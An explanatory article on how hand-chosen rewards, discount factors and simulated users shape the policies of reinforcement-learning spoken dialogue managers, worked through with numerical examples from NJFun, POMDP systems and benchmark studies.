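# Hand-specified rewards in statistical spoken dialogue managers

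## What does a spoken dialogue manager do, and what is its reward for?

A spoken dialogue system is a program that talks with a person, often over the telephone, to help them complete a task such as checking a bank balance or finding a restaurant. The dialogue manager is the component that chooses what the system does next. Designers of commercial systems traditionally wrote out those choices by hand. From the late 1990s, researchers tried reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches by trial and error for the behaviour that earns the most reward, a numerical score given for each call. With this method, the designer specifies only how good the result was, instead of what the system should do in every situation, so the reward has to account for everything the designer cares about.

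### One telephone call

NJFun was an experimental system that gave AT&T employees information about things to do in New Jersey. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) includes a transcript of one call. The system opens with "How may I help you?" and the caller asks for winetasting in Lambertville in the morning. The speech recogniser, which turns audio into words, returns "I'd like to find out wineries the in the Lambertville in the morning".

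The recogniser's output is not a sentence, but it is good enough because the language-understanding component only has to pick out values for the system's slots, the pieces of information it must obtain before it can search its database. NJFun has three slots, for activity, location and time of day. The recogniser also supplies a confidence score, an estimate of how likely its guess is to be right. The dialogue manager uses the slot values and scores to choose what to do next. In this call, it accepts the activity without confirming it, asks whether the caller said Lambertville, asks whether the caller wants to go in the morning, gets a yes to both, and queries the database. A text-to-speech component reads out the result, Poor Richard's Winery, and the caller rates the call "good".

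Two choices in this call recur in nearly every system of the period. One is initiative, meaning who steers the dialogue. NJFun could have opened by asking for an activity name and listening only for that. An open question lets the caller fill all three slots in one answer, but people answer open questions unpredictably, so recognition is less accurate. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reports that in AT&T's commercial systems, the recogniser handled 92.1% of answers correctly after a yes/no question and 77.7% after "How may I help you?"

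The other is confirmation, a question that checks whether the system has a slot's value right. It adds a turn and tries the caller's patience, but without it the system may search for the wrong thing. In another NJFun call the caller wanted a historic site in Stanhope, the recogniser's output included the word "zoo", and the system found the mistake only by asking for confirmation. Confidence scores are not accurate enough for the system to confirm only when they are low. For one deployed AT&T question, Williams plots the effect of every possible threshold, and each one either accepts some errors or rejects some correct answers. In the winery call all three slots had high scores, and the system confirmed two of them anyway. Singh and colleagues remark that some callers like this because it reassures them that the system understands them. Designers disagreed about both choices, which was much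 of the reason for wanting to settle them with data.

### States, actions and policies

To apply a learning algorithm, designers describe the call in terms of states, actions and a policy. The state is a summary of the dialogue so far that ideally contains everything relevant to the next move. NJFun's learning state had seven features, including which slot the system was working on, the recogniser's confidence, how many times the system had already asked, and whether earlier slots had caused problems. The program stored the name of the town outside this state, for the database search. Only 62 states could occur. An action is a move the system can make in a state, such as an open question or a confirmation. A policy, called a strategy in older papers, is the rule that assigns an action to every state. The designers left a choice of two actions in 42 of NJFun's states, which makes 2^42 possible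 policies, or about 4.4 trillion.

A reward follows each action. In the winery call it was 0 after every move until the last, and then 1, because all three slots matched the task the experimenters had set. The algorithm does not chase the next reward. It maximises the expected total over the rest of the call, "expected" because the same question can draw different replies. For an action *a* in a state *s*, the best achievable total is

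Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the expected immediate reward, P is the probability that the call moves to state s′, the sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. NJFun set it to 1, so a reward counted the same whenever it came. The value of each action includes the value of what can follow it, so a single reward after the last turn affects the value of the greeting. Once the algorithm has a Q for every state and action, the policy is to choose the action with the highest Q in the current state.

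States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards form a Markov decision process (MDP) if the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP assumes that the current state is known. This assumption is strong for a telephone system, because the system may have recorded Lambertville when the caller wants Morristown, and nothing in the state would indicate the error.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops the assumption. The system holds only probabilities over what the caller wants, and these make up its belief state. In an example with invented numbers, a caller wants Lambertville, Morristown or Stanhope, each equally likely at the start, and the recogniser returns the right town 70% of the time and each wrong one 15%. If it returns Lambertville, the belief state becomes 0.70 for Lambertville and 0.15 for each of the others. The system asks again,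 and the recogniser returns Morristown. The system then multiplies each belief by the probability that a caller who wanted that town would have produced the new result, and rescales so that the three sum to one. Lambertville and Morristown are now both at 0.45, and Stanhope is at 0.10.

An MDP system like the one Williams used for comparison keeps a single value and overwrites it with each new result. It would now hold Morristown, with no sign of a problem. The POMDP's belief state records the conflict, so a policy can respond by asking another question. If the recogniser had returned Lambertville twice, the belief in Lambertville would have risen to 0.92, even if a conventional system would have rejected both results as too doubtful.

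The drawback of a POMDP is the number of states it needs. Williams counts 1,944 in a toy travel system with three cities, because each combination of caller's goal, caller's utterance and dialogue history is a separate state. A system with four slots of a thousand values each has a trillion possible goals, even before utterances and histories are counted.

### Why learn the policy, and from whom?

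Designers conventionally build a dialogue manager by drawing a flow chart, with a system action in each box and conditions on the arrows between boxes. Williams estimates that a large commercial design takes about 100 pages of charts and covers perhaps 1,000 situations, and thinks ten times that would be more than any one designer could keep in mind. Far more situations can arise, because each different list of recogniser guesses and scores is a new one. Each version of the chart also needs its own test callers, so teams compared only a handful of versions and picked the best. Frampton and Lemon (2009) add, in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, that designing by hand doesn't guarantee the best possible design.

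A flow chart has no explicit criterion for a good call. Its author had some idea of one, but it isn't written in the chart, so nobody can check the boxes against it. A reward function puts the criterion in writing, so people can argue about it.

However, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) estimate in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* that a realistic system needs around 100,000 training dialogues. NJFun's designers could train theirs on 311, from 54 people, because they had kept the state small and the choices few. Collecting 100,000 would have taken more than three hundred experiments of that size, and for much of that time callers would have been talking to a half-trained system that made odd moves.

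So most researchers trained the dialogue manager against a simulated user, a program standing in for callers. The two usually exchanged abstract messages, such as "the destination is Pittsburgh", "yes" or "no", and many later versions added an error model that corrupted some of the messages to imitate misrecognition. Designers based the simulated user's behavior partly on recordings and partly on guesswork. In an early flight-information simulator that Frampton and Lemon describe, the designers had to guess how callers would answer the system's questions, because the system never asked any in their recordings.

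### The usual reward

The standard reward subtracts 1 point per turn (the turn penalty) and adds 20 at the end if the caller's task succeeded (the success reward). Young and colleagues report this version for a tourist-information system. A successful call of eight turns scores 12, and a failed one of the same length scores −8. Not every system used both terms. NJFun's reward was +1 for a completed task and −1 otherwise, regardless of length.

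Designers mostly set the reward's values by hand. Frampton and Lemon found that most of the systems they surveyed based the reward on task completion and dialogue length, with weights chosen "in a fairly ad hoc manner". Williams writes that practitioners working with POMDPs "try different values until optimization yields a reasonable dialog policy". The designer is then judging the policy by looking at it and adjusting the reward until the policy passes, which is odd if the reward is supposed to be the criterion. The alternative was to fit the values to callers' opinions. A method called PARADISE does this by regressing satisfaction ratings on task success and on measures of the dialogue's efficiency and quality.

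### From 1997 to the 2010s

Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini first proposed treating dialogue as an MDP in 1997. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) described dialogue design in general as an optimisation problem whose objective function should reflect whatever matters in the application. They learned a policy for flight enquiries from simulated callers. Others used real callers. Singh and colleagues worked with a train-timetable system and then with NJFun, and in 2000 Marilyn Walker published a policy for a system that read email over the telephone, with callers' satisfaction as its reward. Pietquin and Renals (2002) added a model of the speech recogniser and its errors to the simulation.

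Nicholas Roy and colleagues applied POMDPs to dialogue in 2000. For several years researchers used them only on toy problems, with around 1,000 states and ten actions, while work on MDPs continued. Grouping caller goals made larger systems possible. *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management* (Young, Schatzmann and colleagues, 2007) described a tourist-information system that grouped goals it did not need to distinguish and chose its actions in a much smaller "summary" space. By 2010 two POMDP systems were answering live calls about Pittsburgh buses. They did better than the hand-coded system when speech recognition was poor, but slightly worse when it was good. In a 2013 review, Young and Gašić wrote that commercial deployment was "probably still some way off".

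### Unintended policies

A learning algorithm finds a policy that scores well on the stated reward, but callers may not want to talk to the resulting system. An unintended policy is one that scores well but that its designers would reject if they saw what it does. Pietquin and Renals observed that the quality of a learned strategy depends on the optimisation criterion and on the accuracy of the model of the environment. When a policy is unintended, the fault can lie in either part of the criterion (the weights or the measure of success), in the model of the environment (the simulated user), or in the states and actions that the designer allowed.

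If the weights set a penalty of 1 per turn and a reward of only 2 for success, a policy that completes a task needing at least four turns can score at most −2. A policy that greets the caller and hangs up scores −1, so the algorithm will select it.

Even with sensible weights, the measure of success can be wrong. The flight-information system of 2000 counted a dialogue as successful if it presented any data to the user, on the assumption that the data matched the request. This was harmless in a simulation without recognition errors, but on a real telephone line the system would receive the full reward for success even if it read out flights to the wrong city.

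That simulation would also have misled, because a policy trained on callers whom the system never mishears gains nothing by confirming what they said. Simulated users can behave inconsistently, and Young and Gašić's review warns that POMDP optimisation is "extremely good at exploiting" this, producing policies that score well in simulation but perform poorly in the field.

The simplest methods of listing the actions available in each state include absurd ones, such as greeting the caller in the middle of a call or asking to confirm a value that nobody has asked for yet. Designers often removed these by hand. Singh and colleagues prevented NJFun from saying "goodbye" in its opening state, which the 2000 simulations had allowed. Removing that action stops a badly weighted reward from producing a system that hangs up at once, but it doesn't correct the weights.

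It isn't always obvious which of the four is to blame. Frampton and Lemon point out that the policy learned in the flight simulations of 2000 kept asking for origin, destination and airline even when the answers so far left one matching flight or none. The fault could lie in the state, which had no count of matching flights until the system queried the database. It could also lie in the weights, because the reward penalized the system for the records a query retrieved and so discouraged querying early.

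## How does trading success against length decide what the system says?

A reward with one term for success and another for length determines how many extra turns a given increase in the chance of success is worth. If success earns 20 points and each turn loses 1, an extra question is worth asking when it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. The system makes the same kind of comparison when choosing between an open question and a narrow one, or deciding whether to skip a confirmation. In a small system, the arithmetic can be done by hand.

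### Three ways to get a date

*A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* includes a teaching example in which a system must get a day and a month from a caller and submit them as a form. The system has four actions: ask for the day, ask for the month, ask for both in one open question, or submit the form and close. The state is whatever the two slots contain, which gives 411 states: 366 complete dates, 12 months without a day, 31 days without a month, a start state and an end state. The state doesn't record whether a value is correct, so the system can't respond to a particular mishearing, and its policy can only allow for how often mishearings happen.

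Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert define a cost for the system to minimise:

cost = turn weight × turns + error weight × wrong values + missing weight × empty slots

Submitting the form counts as a turn. The table uses invented weights of 1, 5 and 3 to keep the arithmetic simple. In it, *p* is the probability that a value from the open question is wrong, and *q* is the same probability for a narrow question.

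| Policy | Turns | Wrong values, on average | Empty slots | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close at once | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| One open question, then close | 2 | 2*p* | 0 | 2 + 10*p* |
| Two narrow questions, then close | 3 | 2*q* | 0 | 3 + 10*q* |

The two narrow questions take one more turn than the open one, so they are worth asking only if they are sufficiently more accurate. The gap in accuracy, *p* − *q*, must be greater than the turn weight divided by twice the error weight, which is 0.1 here. In the AT&T figures that Williams reports, the recogniser did about 14 percentage points worse after "How may I help you?" than after a yes/no question. A gap that large would justify the extra turn. If the designer thought wrong dates only half as serious and cut the error weight to 2.5, the gap would have to exceed 0.2, and the system would ask the open question instead.

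Closing at once has the lowest cost when *p* is above 0.5 and *q* is above 0.4. With error rates of 0.7 for the open question and 0.5 for the narrow ones, the costs are 9 for the open question, 8 for the two narrow questions and 7 for closing, so the system's best policy is to submit an empty form and hang up without asking anything. Asking for the day alone and then closing costs 5 + 5*q*. This is always halfway between the costs of closing at once and asking both narrow questions, so it can never be lower than both.

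Whether this policy is a mistake depends on what happens to the form. The weights penalise a wrong value by 5 and an empty slot by 3, so leaving the date blank scores better than getting it wrong. If a clerk calls back everyone whose form is blank, that ranking is reasonable, and a system that mishears half of what callers say probably should hand over to the clerk. If a blank form means that the caller gets nothing, the penalty of 3 is too low.

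At these error rates, any weight above 3.5 on missing values makes the system ask its questions. With a weight of 6, the system never hangs up at once, whatever the error rates, because doing so incurs a penalty of 13, while an open question that gets both values wrong every time incurs only 12. But the system will then submit a date it has almost certainly misheard, because the weights penalize a wrong date less than a blank one. Some designers would object to that policy more than to hanging up at once.

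The example has long been used in teaching. A draft textbook chapter, *Dialogue and Conversational Agents*, repeats it with the same cost and the same threshold for choosing between open and narrow questions, but compares only the two policies that ask something. It also mistakenly defines the last count in the cost as the number of filled slots, whereas Levin and colleagues count the empty ones. That definition would penalize the system for every value it obtained. Closing the dialogue immediately would then be the best policy at every error rate, including zero, because its cost would be a single turn, less than that of any other dialogue.

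### Hanging up as a stage of learning

The same paper also tests the method on flight enquiries with simulated callers. The cost function had four terms, which penalised the number of turns, the number of records retrieved from the database, presenting more flights than a caller could take in, and ending without presenting any. The system always received the simulated caller's answers without errors. Its 111 states were too few to represent city names, so a state could record which facts the caller had supplied but not their values.

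The system learned in epochs, rounds of simulated calls after which the algorithm updated the policy. It first learned to close the dialogue immediately. Under the final policy, reached after 23 epochs, it greeted the caller and asked for origin, destination and airline before querying the database. If nothing matched, it dropped a constraint, and if too much matched, it asked for another. Levin and colleagues describe this policy as similar to those several research groups had designed by hand.

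The retrieval penalty explains why the system asked questions before it looked anything up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each turn subtracts 1 point from the reward and each retrieved record subtracts 0.1. A question that cuts a query from 200 records to 20 saves 18 points and uses one turn, so it is worth asking, but one that cuts it from 12 to 4 saves only 0.8, less than the 1 point lost for the turn. The system's state did not include a count of matching flights, so it could not tell these situations apart and had to choose whatever was best on average.

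Hanging up is harder to explain, since the cost included a penalty for it and the recogniser made no errors. The date system shows how a learner can still adopt this policy at first. If the weights stay at 1, 5 and 3, and the recogniser gets 10% of values from narrow questions and 30% of values from the open question wrong, the best policy is to ask two narrow questions, at a cost of 4. But an untrained system has not yet learned what to do after its first question. If it picks each later action at random from the four, it repeats questions and sometimes closes with a slot still empty. The average cost is then 7.5 for calls that begin by asking for the day and 7.3 for calls that begin with the open question. Hanging up immediately has a cost of 7, so on the evidence so far it is the best first action.

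From the same trial calls, the algorithm learns that the system should close once both slots are full. It also concludes, wrongly, that the system should close when it has only the day. When the algorithm compares the opening moves again under both rules, asking for the day has a cost of 5.5, the open question 5, and hanging up still 7. The new policy is therefore to ask one open question and close. From this round of calls, the algorithm also learns that once the system has the day, asking for the month has a lower cost than closing, which brings the cost of two narrow questions down to 4. The policy then changes a final time, to asking the two narrow questions.

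A learner can pass through all three policies in the table while the weights and recogniser stay the same. Early in training, the system hangs up because it would handle the rest of the call badly, and more training removes this behaviour. At error rates of 0.7 and 0.5, however, hanging up is the best policy under these weights, so more training won't remove it. The designer has to change the weights, improve the recogniser or take the action away. Someone who raises the missing weight after seeing a half-trained system hang up may be trying to fix a fault that isn't in the reward, and the change will have side effects.

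If a handwritten policy scores better than hanging up, then hanging up is not the optimum, whatever the learner does. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues published figures that allow this comparison in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017). They trained four learning algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, such as finding a restaurant or choosing a laptop. They scored each dialogue as 20 for success minus its number of turns, and cut dialogues off at 25 turns. A system that hung up in its first turn would score −1. After 4,000 training dialogues, one of the algorithms, a neural-network method called A2C, averaged below −1 on nine of the 18 tasks.

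A2C's worst result was −6.0, on a laptop task in which the simulated recogniser garbled 15% of what the user meant. It succeeded in 27.3% of those dialogues, which added about 5.5 points to the average score, so the average dialogue must have lasted between 11 and 12 turns. Saying goodbye at once would have scored clearly better. But the hand-written policy scored 8.7 on the same task, with 89.6% of dialogues successful and an average length of about nine turns. A2C's low score therefore came from poor learning, not from a reward that favoured hanging up.

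In the date example, hanging up is optimal because mishearing makes asking a waste of time. The flight experiment left out mishearing, so it could not have produced hanging up as a true optimum of that kind. In the same year, *Fast Reinforcement Learning of Dialog Strategies* (2000) extended the AT&T work to learning with speech recognition errors. It also looked for ways to train on less data, which matters here too because a system that learns from fewer calls handles fewer of them with its early policies.

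Giving the learner points along the way can also shorten the early stage, but it is easy to get wrong. In the date example, a bonus of 2 for every answered question would outweigh the penalty for the extra turn, so the best policy would be to keep asking for the day forever. *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (2015) distinguishes changing the reward function, which also changes the optimal policy, from reward shaping, which does not. Shaping adds points that cancel over a whole dialogue. For example, the designer could give 2 points when an empty slot is filled and take back 2 per full slot when the call closes. Every complete call then has the same total as before, so the ranking of policies is unchanged, but an algorithm that updates its estimates after each turn learns sooner that filling slots is useful.

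### How sure does the system have to be?

With the usual reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn, the decision to confirm depends on the system's belief that it has the right value. Suppose that one slot remains in doubt, with belief *b*, and that a confirmation always exposes an error. If the value turns out to be wrong, the system asks once more, and that question gets the right value with probability 0.8. Leaving out the turns that both options share, the expected rewards are:

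go ahead: 20*b*

confirm: −1 + 20*b* + (1 − *b*)(0.8 × 20 − 1)

The last term is the expected gain from confirming. With probability 1 − *b* the value was wrong, and the system uses another turn for an 80% chance of 20 points, an expected gain of 15 after the one-point turn penalty. Confirming is worthwhile if 15(1 − *b*) is greater than 1, which is true when the belief *b* is below about 0.93.

If success earns only 5, the net gain from catching an error falls to 3, and confirming pays only below about 0.67. The caller in the earlier example who asked for Lambertville, and left the system with a belief of 0.70, would hear a confirmation under the usual reward and none under the smaller one. The threshold moves with the success reward like this:

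| Success reward (turn penalty 1) | Confirm if belief is below |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | never |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

Only the ratio of the success reward to the turn penalty matters, so a reward of 100 with a penalty of 5 gives the same policy as a reward of 20 with a penalty of 1. Penalizing failure has the same effect as raising the success reward, because the benefit of confirming depends on the difference in reward between success and failure. At the usual ratio, a system confirms values it rates as 90% likely to be correct, and the caller will find most of its confirmations unnecessary. The reward has no separate term for how tiresome confirmations are. A designer who wants fewer can raise the turn penalty, but this also makes the system quicker to give up.

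The usual reward gives a single bonus only if every value is correct, so a correct value is worth less when another is likely to be wrong. The system therefore takes less care in calls that are already going badly. Suppose two other slots each have a belief of 0.8 and the system isn't going to confirm them. Both are right 64% of the time, so repairing the slot in question is worth only 64% as much, and the threshold for confirming it drops from 0.93 to 0.89. Levin and colleagues' date system avoids this because it penalizes each wrong value separately, so doubt about the month doesn't affect how carefully the system should treat the day.

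Real confirmations are also less reliable than the calculation assumes. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, estimated how often they fail, using 2,007 utterances from 16 people navigating a virtual city with a Swedish spoken dialogue system. The system could check a word with a fragment such as "Red?", and treated the word as wrong unless the user confirmed it. When the word was right, users failed to confirm it 33% of the time. Skantze thinks this was partly because of the intonation and partly because such fragments were still unusual, so people often didn't realise what they were for.

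If users fail to confirm a third of correct values, and the system then discards those values and asks again with the same 0.8 chance of hearing the answer correctly, the threshold for going ahead without confirming drops from 0.93 to about 0.84 under the usual reward. A policy trained with a simulated user who always answers confirmations properly would still confirm between 0.84 and 0.93, where going ahead would work better.

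The system could also confirm implicitly, by including the word in its next utterance ("Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?") and carrying on unless the user objected. When the word was wrong, 82% of users didn't object. If the reward measures length in turns, an implicit confirmation carries no penalty, because it doesn't take a turn of its own. The best policy would then include one whenever it could, since catching even 18% of errors is an improvement. Skantze measured length in syllables, partly because the total number of syllables was the best predictor of how satisfied his users were. Under that measure, every implicit confirmation is penalized for the syllables it adds.

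His costs come from the recorded dialogues instead of a designer's judgement. Accepting a wrong word costs the syllables that the misunderstanding adds to the dialogue. Rejecting a right one costs the syllables needed to obtain equally useful information again. He then chooses whichever action has the lowest expected cost, given the probability that the recogniser was right. The thresholds differ a great deal from one utterance to the next:

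- "I can see a mailbox" rules out about 78% of the places where the user might be, so a mistake is expensive. With Skantze's figures, accepting the word without any check is cheapest only above a probability of about 0.83, and an explicit question is cheapest from about 0.11 to 0.76.
- "I can see a two storey building" rules out about 12%. Accepting is cheapest above about 0.71 and rejecting below it. The word "two" is never worth a question.
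- "I want to go to an ATM" sets the destination. A misunderstanding costs 262 syllables on average, because the user may walk all the way to the wrong place, and accepting needs a probability of about 0.96.

A fixed reward of 20 and −1 can produce some of this variation, since mistakes that take longer to correct use more turns, but only if mistakes lengthen dialogues with the simulated user as much as they do with real users. Skantze estimated the costs from a system with hand-set thresholds, and new thresholds would change the dialogues and therefore the costs. He proposes repeating the estimate until it stabilises, but had not yet tested the thresholds on users.

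### When giving up beats carrying on

Successful and abandoned calls both end with a closing turn, so that turn cancels out of the comparison. If finishing the task needs *n* more turns and will succeed with probability *s*, carrying on has an expected reward of 20*s* − *n*, and giving up has a reward of 0. A system that needs eight more turns should therefore give up if its chance of success is below 40%. If the success reward were 5 instead of 20, it should give up even when success is certain, because the penalty for eight turns is 8.

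The penalty for turns already taken is the same whatever the system does next, so it doesn't affect the decision to continue. As a call proceeds and the number of turns still needed, *n*, shrinks, a lower chance of success is enough to justify continuing. A policy that gives up because a task is too long will therefore tend to do so at the start, saying goodbye right after the greeting.

Under the usual reward, the more common danger is that the system keeps trying for too long. Suppose it is stuck on one last slot, and each attempt takes a turn and has the same probability of succeeding. Another attempt is worth making as long as that probability is above 1 in 20. At 1 in 10, the caller will have to answer the same question ten times on average, yet the expected net gain is still 10 points. If eight attempts have failed and the probability hasn't changed, the ninth has the same expected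 value as the first. In practice, repeated failures are a sign that the probability is lower than it seemed, but a policy can take account of that only if the state keeps a count of attempts, as NJFun's did. The benchmark that Casanueva and colleagues built ends such loops with a 25-turn limit, which is separate from the reward.

Designers can make giving up less attractive by subtracting points for failure. If failure loses 20 points and success earns 20, another attempt is worth making as long as its chance of success is at least 1 in 40. This prevents premature goodbyes but makes the loops longer. The penalty must also apply to early goodbyes. If it applies only when the system presents a wrong answer, hanging up becomes more attractive because it avoids the penalty.

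### The discount factor

Discounting multiplies each reward by a factor γ for every turn that passes before it arrives. The large reward in a dialogue comes at the end, so discounting adds another penalty for length.

Casanueva and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 with their reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn. If an eight-turn success takes one more turn, the ninth turn adds a penalty of slightly less than one point after discounting, and the success reward shrinks by 1%. Together these lower the discounted total by 1.11, compared with 1 without discounting. The difference is small, but it means the algorithms were trained on a slightly different quantity from the one in the published results, which subtract the undiscounted number of turns.

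Smaller discount factors have a larger effect. At 0.95, the threshold for confirming a value under the usual reward falls from 0.93 to about 0.87. With a discount factor of 1, a designer would have to raise the turn penalty to about 1.9 to get the same threshold. If one system discounts at 0.95 and another doesn't discount, someone who compares only their stated rewards could miss that discounting nearly doubles the effective turn penalty in the first.

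The discount differs from a turn penalty in its effect on failed calls. At a discount factor of 0.9, a ninth turn takes 1.39 points off a successful call but only 0.43 off a failed one, because the failed call has no bonus to shrink and its later penalties count for less. However long a failed call goes on, its penalties never total more than 10 points. The discount therefore gives the system less reason to be quick when a call is going badly than when it is going well, which is probably the reverse of what a caller stuck in a hopeless conversation would want.

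When failure carries a penalty, discounting can favor delay. If NJFun's designers had used a discount factor of 0.95, delaying a failure by ten turns would have reduced its penalty from 1 to 0.60. Since their reward had no turn penalty, the best policy in a call that was bound to fail would have been to keep talking. A turn penalty usually prevents this, but not always. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a turn penalty of 1, delaying a failure by one turn increases the return whenever the failure penalty is above 19.

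## Which numbers did designers choose for POMDP systems, and how much did they matter?

The first POMDP dialogue manager used much larger numbers than the usual 20 and −1. Roy, Pineau and Thrun described it in *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (2000). They built it for Flo, a prototype nursing-home robot that could tell people the time, their medication schedule or what was on television, and could drive to the kitchen or the bedroom. Flo's reward was 100 for doing what the user wanted, −1 for a relevant question and −100 for most other actions. The penalty for driving off wrongly was even larger, though the paper doesn't give the figure, because a wrong answer only irritates people, while a robot that leaves the room at the wrong time can have much worse consequences for them. In the sample dialogue, Flo also loses 100 for asking a user to repeat an unclear request,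 as much as for a wrong answer, and Roy and colleagues don't explain why.

*Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Dialogue Management*, by Williams, Poupart and Young, uses smaller numbers for a toy travel system that sells tickets between three cities. The system earned 10 for selling the right ticket and lost 10 for selling the wrong one. It lost 5 for giving up and 1 for most other turns. Williams and colleagues justify the order of these penalties but not their sizes. They reason that abandoning a hopeless call is less bad than selling the wrong ticket, and that short calls are better than long ones if nothing else differs.

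Bui, van Schooten and Hofs, in *Practical dialogue manager development using POMDPs*, used almost the same values, without giving a reason, for a system that gives rescuers a route for evacuating people from an unsafe tunnel. Williams and colleagues had noted that accuracy matters more in a financial transaction than in a weather enquiry. By the same argument, the penalty for a wrong route through a tunnel should be far larger than the penalty for a wrong ticket, but both are 10.

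Bui and colleagues also modelled Ritel, a telephone system that answers general questions. They used a simple reward of 1 for answering the right question, −1 for answering a wrong one, and 0 for everything else. There was no turn penalty, but the simulated caller had a 10% chance of hanging up on each turn, so a slow system answered fewer questions. Changing that probability would change how quickly the policy tried to answer, even if the reward stayed the same.

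*Spoken dialog systems as an application of POMDPs* (Williams, 2010) includes a teaching example in which a system must either save or delete something, with a larger penalty for deleting wrongly than for saving wrongly. The usual reward of 20 and −1 comes from a group at Cambridge. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) used it as their baseline in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, citing consistency with the group's earlier work.

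| System | Right result | Wrong result | Ordinary question | Giving up | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flo, nursing-home robot | +100 | −100, more for a wrong movement | −1 | no such action | wrong movements do more harm than wrong answers |
| Travel tickets | +10 | −10 | −1 | −5 | a wrong ticket is worse than an abandoned call |
| Tunnel routes | +10 | −10 | −1 | −5 | none |
| Ritel, question answering | +1 | −1 | 0 | no such action | simplicity |
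| Save or delete | +5 | −10 for a wrong save, −20 for a wrong deletion | −1 | no such action | none |
| Cambridge systems | +20 | 0 | −1 | no separate value | consistency with earlier work |

Only the ratios within a row matter, as with the usual reward. The gap between a right and a wrong result is 20 points in the travel, tunnel and Cambridge systems, so these systems should ask whenever a question raises the chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points. Flo's gap is 200 points, so it should ask whenever the gain is more than half a percentage point.

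Roy and colleagues complained that their policy was "overly cautious" and wouldn't commit itself until it was completely certain, but the rewards they chose encouraged this, since an error lost 100 points and a question lost only 1. They compared the policy with an MDP version of the same dialogue manager in tests with three people, who labelled each of the robot's actions as correct, acceptable or wrong. For the second user, whom the recogniser understood poorly, the POMDP took longer to satisfy a request (2.5 against 1.86 on the paper's measure of time) but made fewer errors (0.1 per request against 0.83). By the stated reward, avoiding those errors far outweighed the extra questions.

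As a remedy, they proposed a penalty that rises with each question. If it started at 1 point and doubled each time, the eighth question would lose 128 points, more than a right answer earns. The system would have to commit to an answer before then, provided that its state included a count of the questions.

### Averaging the reward over a belief state

Because a POMDP system has only a belief state, it takes the reward an action would earn in each possible state and averages these, weighting each by its probability:

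ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a)

Here b(s) is the belief that the caller is in state *s*, and r(s, a) is the designer's reward for action *a* in that state. This covers only the next action. To plan ahead, the system adds the value of the belief state it expects to be in afterwards:

V(b) = max [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

The maximum is over actions, *o* is what the recogniser might return next, and b′ is the belief state after hearing it. The first term is always slightly negative for a question, so asking one can be worthwhile only through the second term, if it leads to beliefs that make a better action possible.

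In the save-or-delete example, suppose the system believes that the user wants to save with probability 0.4 and to delete with probability 0.6. Saving has an expected reward of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −4, and deleting has 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5. If the system had to act at once, it should save, even though the user more probably wants to delete.

It can also ask, for 1 point. In Williams's example, the recogniser gets the word right 70% of the time, returns the other word 10% of the time and hears only a mumble otherwise. He gives these figures for a user who wants to save, and the calculation here assumes the same for deletion, with no discounting. If both wishes are equally likely at the start, the first clear answer takes the system's belief to 87.5%. What it should do next depends on which word it heard:

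| After the first clear answer | Act now | Ask again |
|---|---|---|
| "Save" | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| "Delete" | 1.9 | 2.6 |

So the system saves after hearing "save" once, but deletes only after hearing "delete" a second time, which raises the belief to 98%. This follows from the −20 penalty, so designers didn't have to write a rule that deletions need confirming. A large part of the attraction of POMDPs was that the designer specifies how bad each mistake is, and the system computes how certain it must be before acting.

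The calculation depends on the probabilities as much as on the penalties. It treats the second "delete" as independent evidence, but a recogniser that mishears a word once because of the speaker's accent is likely to mishear it the same way again. The true chance of a wrong deletion would then be higher than 2%, and a larger penalty would only partly compensate.

### Penalties for inappropriate questions

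Oddly, Ritel would ask callers to confirm information before they had said anything. Bui and colleagues mention that Williams had seen the same behaviour.

A policy might do this because people's replies to a confirmation are easier to recognise. By Williams's figures, the AT&T systems got 92.1% of yes/no answers right, but only 77.6% of answers to a question about city and state. Suppose a caller could be leaving from only two cities, both equally likely, with these accuracies, rewards of 10, −10 and −1, and no discounting. "Are you leaving from Boston?" then gives the system more information than "Where are you leaving from?", and either question loses 1 point. The best policy that opens with the confirmation scores about 7.5 on average, compared with about 7.1 for the best one that opens with the ordinary question. Without some extra penalty, the system would never ask the ordinary question.

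The advantage is only about 0.4 points, so a small penalty removes it. Williams and colleagues' travel system lost 3 points instead of 1 for confirming a city that the caller hadn't yet mentioned, and the tunnel system lost 2. Bui and colleagues left Ritel's penalties unchanged and raised the reward for asking an open question to slightly above 0, which was enough. Such a bonus has to stay small, because a system with no turn penalty could otherwise score well by asking questions until the caller hung up.

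None of this was possible in a system like Flo. Whether a confirmation is appropriate depends on what the caller has said so far, and Williams and colleagues point out that earlier POMDP models had no record of that. They added to the state a record of how often the caller has mentioned each of the two cities: not at all, once, or more than once, which counts as confirmed. The designer can then penalize the system for confirming a city the caller has not mentioned.

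The size of the penalty is still a guess. Williams and colleagues argue that behaving inappropriately is less serious than getting the caller's goal wrong, which puts the penalty somewhere below 10. That doesn't explain why one premature confirmation should be as bad as three ordinary turns, when Bui and colleagues thought it as bad as two. Neither group reports asking callers. Some premature confirmations would also help callers. If nine in ten callers leave from the same station, guessing that station first would save most of them time, but a fixed penalty is the same for this guess as for any other.

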